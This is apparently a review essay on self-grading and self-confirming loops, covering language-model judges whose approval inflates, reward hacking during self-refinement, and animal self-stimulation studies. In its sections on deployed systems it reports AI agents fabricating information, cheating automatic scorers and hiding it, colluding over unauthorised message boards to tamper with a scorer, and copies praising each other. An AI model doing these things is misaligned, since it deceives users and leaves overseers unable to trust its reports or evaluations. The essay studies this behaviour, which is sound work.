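The lemma's assumptions nearly contain its conclusion, because they already state that full marks are always available and always bring a higher reward than honest work. The proof only has to add that honest work can't make up the loss later, which follows because no later reward exceeds 1. The lemma is more useful for showing when the incentive to inflate grades disappears. A model that gets every sum right can honestly give itself a 1 each time, so it gains nothing by inflating its grades.

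### Training against a judge that sees the answer

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a single-author preprint, studied a loop in which a model's answer has to win a favourable verdict, whereas Africa and Ting's models only had to write down a higher number. Qwen3-4B answered each school maths problem four times, then judged its answers without seeing the correct one. Training made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Afterwards, the model accepted 94% of its answers to new problems, up from 72%, but only 20% of them were correct, compared with 21% before.

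The model's wrong answers became more convincing during training, though not longer. When Zhou kept the original judge fixed, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after it, so the model had not simply become a more lenient judge. In a control that rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy did not grow, and accuracy rose by 3 points.

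Other judges that had taken no part in the training made the same mistakes. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model, and from 57% to 77% for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma that passed an answer only if all three agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in its best run. When Zhou then used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

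Zhou argues that this happens because a judge responds mainly to how plausible a finished answer looks. If several judges respond to the same signs of plausibility, training that strengthens those signs misleads all the judges at once.

The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou kept that share high by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning, so the 74-point gap comes from an artificial set-up. With reasoning allowed, the model's accuracy was 84% before training and the gap was 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions the model mostly got right, there was no inflation. Harder tasks can produce a large gap without any such restriction. A small Qwen model solved about 30% of recent programming problems, but when it judged its own answers, its pass rate was 27.5 points higher, even before training.

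Whether a model enters the loop also depends partly on chance. Zhou repeated the maths experiment five times with a Gemma model. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Refinement without retraining

A model's outputs can also drift towards what the model itself scores highly while its parameters stay fixed. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge of 23 college application essays. The judge commented on each essay and scored it from 1 to 10, and the author then rewrote it, five times in all. Three people with humanities backgrounds then scored each version by the same criteria, without seeing the other versions.

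GPT-3.5's scores as judge rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell at the last rewrite. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw only one version at a time, gave scores close to the human ones. The model could therefore judge the essays about as well as people did, but not when it could see the history of the exchange.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The gap between the judge's scores and the human raters' scores was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of rounds, but not statistically significant when one saw more than the other. The researchers suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were less inflated, and human scores were rising again by the later rewrites.

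Later experiments with other models show that a few rounds of refinement often help. *GIER* (2025) measured refinement against labels that did not come from the model. On a fact-checking task, the share of relevant evidence the model found rose by 8.3%, 5.4% and 1.7% in the first three rounds, hardly changed in the fourth, and fell by 0.9% in the fifth. The model's verdicts never became more accurate.

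The change can be much sharper. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly refined its advice to Japanese rice growers.

| Average score | Original text | Best round | After ten refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (third) | 2.64 |
| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (fourth) | 5.18 |

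Both groups of evaluators registered the decline. But the language models still rated the advice in the last text better than in the first, while the scientists rated it much worse.

A model's earlier drafts can reduce its accuracy even when nobody scores them. *Contextual Drag* (2026) compared two ways of using extra computation with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Accuracy gradually declined when the model refined its own drafts, but rose steadily when it made independent attempts and the most common answer was chosen. The vote here only selects an answer, whereas a majority-vote reward also trains the model on it. GPT-OSS-20B was among the models most affected by errors in earlier drafts, so the decline may be milder in other models.

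### Correct marking on too few questions

A loop's scores can overstate its progress even if every answer is graded correctly against an answer key. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four new versions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a set of test questions that stayed the same in every round.

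With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 questions not used in the selection. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. This is the same selection effect that inflated test results in the ten-hero game, and its size is about what chance would produce. If four versions each have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent, the best scores about 12 points too high on 16 questions and about 3 points too high on 256. Repeating the selection over many rounds adds to the error.

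The first rewrite of a short instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of proposals were better than the version they would replace. Hu and Tang describe a possible form of lock-in, in which a version that got a lucky score prevents better versions from replacing it. Some of their results fit this explanation, but they did not isolate its effect. In the one setting where they drew new questions every round, the final improvement was no larger.

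They recommend scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 questions that the loop has never used. This removes the bias on average, though a single estimate is still off by about 6 points. Using more questions for selection made the reported score more accurate. It also increased the real gain on TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, but not on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

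More questions do not help if the test has a blind spot. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that an agent can raise its measured score at every accepted update while its true score falls. The test in the proof counts only tasks solved within a time limit. Suppose an agent can solve 20 tasks, but none within the limit. Each update makes it fast enough at one task and unable to solve another. After ten updates, its measured score has risen from 0 to 10, but it can solve only 10 of the original 20 tasks. A later test with a long enough time limit would reveal the loss.

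### Confidence during debates and reasoning

The experiments so far mostly concern scores. The evidence is mixed on whether a loop also stops a model from taking in new information.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) arranged debates among ten models on six policy questions. Each debate had three rounds of speeches. After every speech, each debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on winning. In one set of debates, a model faced an identical copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally capable. Since only one side can win, the two bets should add up to 100.

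Average confidence was 64.1% after the opening speeches and 75.2% after the closing ones. In 35% of these debates, both sides ended above 75%. When Prasad and Nguyen told debaters that each side had exactly a 50% chance of winning, average confidence began at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%, though no debate ended with both sides above 75%. In another test, they asked debaters to consider why the opponent could win, and confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%.

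Part of the rise may come from when the debaters bet. Each one bet after writing its own speech and before seeing its opponent's speech in the same round, so it always had one more argument for its side than against it, though a careful reasoner would allow for that. The debaters also had to defend the side they were given, and the questions had no known answer. The result is good evidence that arguing inflates a model's stated chance of winning, but it does not show how the same model would treat a fact that proved it wrong.

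He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether reasoning pushes a model further in the direction it already leaned. Their measure relies on a rule for rational belief. If you expect further thought to raise your probability from 60% to 70%, you should move to 70% now. Changes in belief should therefore be unpredictable from the starting belief. The researchers fitted the line

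change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

across many questions, and M is the Martingale Score. It is zero for an ideal reasoner. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 moves upwards by 0.06 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.3.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4, on forecasts, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read each stage of the reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed. When a model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically hardly changed the score. Oddly, the three negative scores all came from models told to keep to their starting belief.

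Debate between two copies gave mixed results. For forecasts, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, but none differed significantly from zero. For papers, all 18 scores were positive, 11 of them significantly. These results do not contradict Prasad and Nguyen's finding, because a debater's confidence in winning can rise while the belief expressed in the debate does not change.

In the forecasts, set-ups with scores further from zero made worse predictions, and at a score of about 0.04 the predictions were worse than answering 50% to everything. This counts against the harmless explanation of a positive score, in which models simply begin too cautiously and then move towards a belief they had good reason to hold. However, the finding is a correlation across set-ups, and it did not appear for the papers. He, Shirado and colleagues studied only what models do with their own reasoning, and leave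 the response to new outside evidence for later work.

### Advice against a first answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested that response directly. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and then gave a final answer. In half of the conditions, the researchers deleted the first answer from the conversation so that the model had no record of having chosen, which is impossible to do with people. They measured confidence from the probability the model gave to each option, not from what it wrote about its confidence.

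Their main results come from Gemma 3 12B, on 2,000 questions in each condition. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer, and seeing that answer made it overconfident by 21 points. When the answer was hidden and it had no advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated.

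The model was not blindly copying the answer it saw. In a simpler test about odd and even numbers, the researchers replaced the model's correct first answer with a wrong one. The model then gave a final answer different from the one shown 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the answer shown was its own.

The opposite error appeared when advice contradicted the model. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as the rule allows. A fall that large would take the model in the example to about 37%, and it would switch. When Gemma's initial confidence was below 77%, it changed most of its answers even if the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss.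 Gemma gave supporting advice almost exactly the right weight.

The two errors partly offset each other. When the advice opposed its first answer, Gemma switched in 39% of cases if that answer was visible and 85% if it was hidden. With the answer visible, it ended only slightly overconfident. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also held on to visible answers more than hidden ones, and GPT-4o gave opposing advice too much weight as well. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

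Showing Gemma its own answer made it harder to sway, but a plain contradiction still had a large effect. These results count against the simple claim that a model stops responding to correction once it has confirmed its own answer. The greater difficulty for correction may be that bad advice also works, since a user who wrongly insists can talk such a model out of a right answer.

*CRAwDAD* (2025) reports more encouraging results from having two different models debate questions about cause and effect. In 577 cases, the first speaker began with a wrong answer and more than 90% confidence, and the debate corrected it. High confidence therefore did not always prevent correction. But models that conceded often became more confident in the new answer than they had been in the old one, so a model persuaded of a mistake may also hold it more firmly.

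Feedback from a model's own failures may affect it less than an opponent's argument does. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* quotes a researcher who said that a chatbot "didn't know that it was bad" at the drawing game Pictionary after playing it badly. The researchers think it might learn this over thousands or millions of games.

### What makes a self-check informative

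A favourable verdict is evidence only if right answers receive it more often than wrong ones. We can calculate from Zhou's figures how much evidence a verdict provided. In the table, the same Qwen model judges each answer either by looking at it or by solving the problem without seeing it and comparing the results. About 20% of the answers were correct.

| Method and stage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
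|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the answer, before training | 96% | 65% | 28% |
| Looks at the answer, after training | 97% | 91% | 21% |
| Solves the problem first, after training | 97% | 1% | 96% |

After training, when a judge that looked at the answer accepted it, the odds that the answer was right rose by a factor of only 0.97/0.91, or about 1.07. These verdicts had become almost as uninformative as wins in a simulator that always reports success. When the judge solved the problem first, acceptance multiplied the odds by almost 100.

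Hiding the proposed answer from the judge was unnecessary. Zhou first told the judge to recalculate and to reject anything doubtful, but it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, with the proposed answer still in view, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%.

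The inflation did not occur when the training reward came from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. In three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But accuracy stayed flat, so removing the false reward was not enough to make the model learn.

The remedy worked so well partly because the judge was far better at the task than the author. The judge solved 93% of the problems, while the author, which could not write out its reasoning, solved about 20%. Committing to an answer first can backfire when the judge is weak. Zhou had a judge choose the best of 16 programs in a programming test that involved no training. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the share of chosen programs that worked was 59 points, and it grew to 64 when the judge had to write its own solution first. With an 8-billion-parameter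 judge, writing a solution first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23.

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a guide for engineers, advises them to separate the maker from the checker and warns that a loop without a real check gives the model no new information. Separation alone is not enough, since Zhou's Llama and Gemma judges were separate from the maker and still accepted most of its errors. A checker helps to the extent that its errors differ from the maker's. This is easier to achieve by running the code against tests than by asking another model to read it, as long as the tests cover what matters.

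Known answers can also show how far to trust a model as judge, but only if nobody used them to set that model up. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its instructions until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small set of software projects. With the same instructions, it agreed with the labels 51.9% of the time on the full set.

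## Observations of AI systems in use

The problem of systems grading their own work appeared long before language models. Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program of the same name that searched for new concepts and rules of thumb in fields such as mathematics, chip design and a war game. It rated each concept and rule from 0 to 1,000. This rating, called Worth, was meant to reflect how useful the item had been. When several rules applied to a task, the program chose the one with the highest Worth, other things being equal.

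One of the first rules that the program wrote, H59, quickly reached a rating of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what the rule was doing so well. He monitored it and found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This is wireheading, because the rule got its rating by writing to the record that determined it. H59 added its name only to conjectures that already had a high rating, so its record showed only successes.

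Other ratings could fall, as when the rating of the energy gun, a weapon in the war game, dropped from 500 to 100 after many simulated battles because ships could carry enough armour to be immune to it. The gun's rating depended on battle results, which could be unfavourable, whereas H59's credit came from a list that H59 could edit.

Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rules couldn't change it. Another rule was that all rules written by the program were terrible and should be eliminated, but luckily that rule was one of the first the program eliminated.

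Lenat does not say how long H59 would have kept its rating if he had left it alone. In the war-game project, he reviewed the program's work about every 12 hours of machine time, deleted rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the result. He thought the program would have corrected some of the errors he removed, but only after wasting a lot of time on them.

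The war game is also a case where exploiting a simulator's oddities did no harm. Players designed fleets of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules, and EURISKO practised in simulated battles under the same rules. Its fleets won a national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Many of the designs relied on loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat accepts that little of this would apply to a real navy, but his goal was to win the tournament, which had the same loopholes as the simulator.

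### False reports of success

Today's agents can give false reports of their work. Sometimes the system has information showing that the report is false, and only the user is misled. In other cases, the system may rely on its own false report in later work, and only then is it in a self-confirming loop.

The Verge article *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a test of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Researchers asked it for a brownie recipe with online references. In its chain of thought, the working text it produces before answering, the model noted that it couldn't access web addresses, but it did not tell the user. The correct information was in the model's own reasoning, so the model was not misled.

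Users have reported similar behaviour in everyday work. The blog post *o3 Is a Lying Liar* collects complaints about OpenAI's o3, including one from a user who said it tried to sneak fabricated information into his email drafts. These anecdotes don't show how often the behaviour occurs. Most users see only the finished text, so they can't tell whether the model's reasoning contained the truth.

Asking the system afterwards is a better way to separate the two cases. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to confess when it had broken the rules. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports this version's results on five evaluations for hallucination, which is when a model presents invented information as fact.

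| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model therefore confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed after about 21% of the answers without one. Some of its correct confessions may have been guesses, but if it confessed after 21% of the hallucinations it failed to detect, it must have detected about 91% of all hallucinations. A confession multiplied the odds that an answer contained a hallucination by about 4.5, so it was much more informative than a favourable verdict from Zhou's judge after training.

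These results suggest that a model trained to report what it has made up can usually identify it. They don't show that an ordinary model does this while it works, and according to the article, models won't confess to behaviour they don't know is wrong. Hallucination evaluations also don't show how often models make things up in normal use.

On this evidence, most false reports mislead the user rather than the system. But a false report can start a loop if it remains in the conversation. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, a model changed its answer less often when it could see its earlier answer. An agent on a long task may see its earlier reports at every later step.

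### Copies that praise each other

When two copies of a model talk, each one's output becomes the other's input. For its 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's behaviour and safety tests, Anthropic connected two copies and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had moved to themes such as cosmic unity, often with emoji or blank messages.

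The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations of 30 turns each, an average of 96 times per conversation. One conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, someone who read the transcripts says that nearly the same sequence occurred in all of them.

Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which the model had a specific task or role, so it did not occur only when the model had nothing else to do. When Anthropic showed Claude the transcripts and asked for its interpretation, Claude concluded that such conversations should continue. This was another favourable judgment from the same model, so it adds little evidence that the conversations were worthwhile.

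When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but typically stopped before the spiritual phase. So they do not always continue to that phase when they can stop, though this doesn't establish whether they could leave it once there.

The cause is unsettled. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the conversations to repeatedly copying a picture with AI, which tends to end in a caricature. A slight bias at each step could produce this kind of drift. If, hypothetically, each message were 10% more effusive than the last, the messages would be about twice as effusive after seven steps and 17 times as effusive after 30. Short conversations would then seem fairly normal even though the same process was under way.

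The conversations do not always drift toward the same topic. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises later tests in which Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models, with varied opening instructions. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, at about 72%, and for Opus 4, at about 35%. Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself, and Claude Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty, each in about half of its conversations. The 35% for Opus 4 need not conflict with the earlier 90–100%, because a conversation can explore consciousness without having it as its main topic. These topic figures don't measure whether the newer models still end up praising each other.

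The copies in the open-ended conversations had no task, so they could not mistake praise for success at one. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gave two agents the task of running a small shop in the company's offices. Claudius ran the shop, and Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, setting Claudius's targets and receiving its reports. Both used the same underlying model, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5.

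Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash announced an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents" as the ultimate achievement. Claudius called this the ultimate recognition and repeated the claim in a list of results. This comes closer to a self-confirming loop than the false reports to users, because one copy treated another copy's boast as evidence of success. The messages alone don't show whether either agent used the claim in a later business decision.

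Anthropic eventually stopped the night-time conversations with what it calls more aggressive prompting. It says only that they happened "sometimes", and it had no comparison shop run by agents from different models. The shop's profits improved during this phase, but the models, tools and instructions also changed.

Cash, the shop's chief executive, was supposed to impose discipline on Claudius, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite Cash, and notes that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before replying to customers helped more. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

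The agents could still accept a correction from outside. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for later delivery until an employee told them that a 1958 US law prohibits such contracts. Cash then cancelled the plan.

### Agents that work on the score

Agents that spend the night congratulating each other fit the idea that a system that can supply its own success will settle for that. But agents facing an automatic scorer have worked hard to get around it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found so much cheating in its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not reliably measure the model's ability.

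METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
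|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

How testers count cheating can change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, with four honest successes, two honest failures and four cheating attempts that get a passing score. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester leaves out the cheating attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The first rate suggests a horizon below 20 hours, and the other two suggest one above it. Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that the remaining ones are typical. In METR's tests, it also removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

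METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust. To conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, it had to rely on evidence from outside the compromised tests, namely the long-term trend and other benchmark results, including scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

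The detected cheating rate was higher than for any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. But METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks also affect the rate, so figures from different tests are hard to compare. In 2025, The Decoder reported that METR had found o3 manipulating rewards in about 1–2% of test cases. This figure doesn't measure how often o3 cheats in ordinary use.

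A model can get a false pass without believing it solved the task. Based partly on incidents OpenAI had shared, METR also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, which suggests that the model had some information about what it had done wrong. The cheating made the scores misleading to people, but METR's results don't show that it made the model overconfident.

In July 2026, other tests of OpenAI agents led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately on cybersecurity tasks, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seemed to be understanding how the automatic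 scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended because of accidental faults in the tests, so the agents could pass only by getting the scorer to accept something else. They soon found a general way to produce the required answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check their method and disqualify them for cheating.

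The agents got this belief from a published paper about the test. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. Instead, many spent days trying to deceive or tamper with the scorer.

Their mistake resembles that of the shopkeeper who never cuts her prices because she wrongly expects a price war. An agent that holds back an answer can't find out whether it would have passed. But some of these agents risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their runs, to gather information for the others, rather than simply waiting in a comfortable routine. They also wrongly believed that they would fail, whereas an agent in a loop of simulated success wrongly believes that it is doing well.

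Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, says the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Other agents said they wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though many were trying to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer. These stated reasons are useful evidence, but a model's explanation of an action may not describe the internal process that caused it.

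The number of agents involved doesn't give a base rate either. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most did not join the message board. The 1,200 that did influenced each other and shared the same ideas, so they can't be treated as independent cases. An internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and describe those agents as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small part of the activity. The investigation mainly covered one week and did not cover events during the models' training.

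Activity declined after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators do not know why so many runs stopped then. This sequence does not show that the agents were satisfied, had given up or had corrected their belief about the scorer, so we can't infer from it how long they would have continued.

To find the cause of the Hugging Face incident, investigators would have to examine training as well as the incident itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. A full investigation could take weeks or months. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI said in a separate presentation that agents used unauthorised message boards during training as early as May. If those agents earned higher rewards by doing so, training may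 have made such behaviour more likely, but the July investigation did not test this.

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warns that if later models show less visible cheating, they may have learned to avoid detection rather than to stop cheating. It says that telling these possibilities apart would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide.

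## Evidence from animals and people

In the experiments that gave wireheading its name, rats pressed a lever that sent a weak electric current into their brains. James Olds and Peter Milner published the first results in 1954. They had planned to stimulate a different part of the brain, but Olds was new to the surgery and his first electrode missed its target (Norgren, 2015, *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*). The rat with the misplaced electrode kept returning to the spot where it had received the current.

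SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* summarises the results for 15 rats with electrodes in various places. Each day, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes. The researchers counted how many 30-second intervals contained a response. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, in the forebrain, responded in 75–92% of intervals while the lever worked and in 6–21% while it didn't. Two rats with electrodes in another area never responded while the lever worked but responded in 21–31% of intervals while it didn't, so they seem to have been avoiding the current.

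Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports later experiments with more sites. In one sample of 76 sites, stimulation was rewarding at 36 and unpleasant at 11. The rate of pressing varied greatly.

| Location of electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Part of the midbrain | Up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | Often about 5,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Forebrain and nearby areas | About 200 to 3,000 |
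| No reward, after the first hour | About 5 or fewer |

### How long the rats kept pressing

Popular accounts often merge the 1954 experiment with later ones. A French teaching sheet from ENS Lyon describes a rat with a septal electrode that stimulates itself nonstop and no longer takes time to eat. Macmillan's textbook caption *Olds and Milner experiment* describes rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressing a lever thousands of times an hour. But the 1954 sessions lasted three hours, and none of the 15 electrodes was in the hypothalamus. The thousands of presses come from the later work. In that work, one rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had the lever for an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours.

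Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing a lever to stimulate their brains. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave a rat unlimited access to stimulation for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 in all. The researchers ended the test and saw no sign that the rat would have stopped. This is the longest loop described here, but it involved only one rat. That rat must at least have been drinking, since a rat can't live 20 days without water.

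Some rats chose stimulation over food. HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints part of a 1956 article in which Olds describes a rat that had gone 24 hours without food. He put it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms and stimulated its brain halfway along the right one. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there, never reaching the food.

In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid after every three stimulations to get three more. Well-fed rats endured much more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal. These tests show that an animal can work hard for a signal that doesn't benefit its body, but they were too short to show that a rat with food always available would starve. The rats also couldn't secure a permanent supply of stimulation, so the tests don't show whether they would have defended such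 a supply or become passive.

Switching off the current broke the loop quickly. The first rat to use a lever pressed it about once every five seconds. When Olds cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and fell asleep. But it retained what it had learned, and a single free stimulation, with the current back on, started it pressing again.

### Mice that accept a foot shock

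An electrode stimulates whatever cells are near its tip. Researchers can now be more selective by giving chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and activating them with a laser. Many experiments target neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, because the activity of these neurons resembles the prediction error in reinforcement learning. This error is the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward it expected.

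Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice readily learned to press a lever to stimulate these neurons, without any natural reward. Mice pressing for food slow down as they fill up, but these mice did not. When the researchers changed how many presses each stimulation required, the mice changed how fast they pressed. This suggests they were trying to maintain a certain rate of stimulation.

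*Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* tested whether punishment would stop such mice. The mice stimulated their own dopamine neurons by poking their noses into a hole. For an hour a day on three days, every third stimulation came with a half-second foot shock. Some mice quickly cut back, while others carried on. In a separate test, the two groups were willing to do similar amounts of work for one stimulation, so a stronger desire for the reward does not obviously explain the difference. But the groups had stimulated themselves different amounts, which may have influenced how they responded to the shocks.

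A statistical method sorted the mice into these groups by their behaviour during the punishment sessions. Such methods can split animals into types even when they differ only by degree. But the same pattern appears with drugs. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, let mice give themselves cocaine and then added a risk of foot shock. Only a fraction of the mice kept taking the drug. So being able to produce its own reward is not enough to make a mouse resist correction, at least when the correction is this immediate and painful.

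### Learning more from good news

People can also form an inflated view of their choices without any control over the reward. A simple model of learning keeps an estimate of how good each option is and updates it after every result:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate).

At a learning rate of 0, a result leaves the estimate unchanged, and at a rate of 1, it replaces the estimate. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, fitted a model with learning rates to people's choices. Participants in one experiment saw only the result of the option they chose, while those in the other also saw what the rejected option would have given. The fitted learning rates were higher for results that favoured the participant's choice, whether the chosen option succeeded or the rejected one failed.

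An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the learner uses a rate of 0.3 for successes and 0.1 for failures. If success counts as 1, failure as 0 and the current estimate is V, the average change per attempt is

0.5 × 0.3 × (1 − V) − 0.5 × 0.1 × V.

This is zero when 0.15 × (1 − V) = 0.05 × V, which gives V = 0.75. The learner therefore comes to overrate the option by 25 percentage points on average, however many accurate results it sees. Starting from 0.5, the average reaches 0.72 after ten attempts. The estimate still fluctuates from result to result, with a standard deviation of about 0.13.

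The bias also slows correction. If the option stops working completely, a learner at 0.75 needs four failures to drop below 0.5. It would need two if its learning rate for failures were also 0.3.

Now suppose the learner sees the results of both options. For the option it rejects, it gives failures more weight than successes, the reverse of how it treats the option it chooses. One option succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%.

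| Learner | Average estimate for the 60% option | Average estimate for the 40% option |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Biased, keeps choosing the 60% option | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Biased, keeps choosing the 40% option | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The option the learner keeps choosing looks much better to it than the other. Unlike a learner that suffers from the hot stove effect, it sees all the evidence it needs but misjudges it. A long enough run of bad luck can make it switch, but the bias then favours the new choice.

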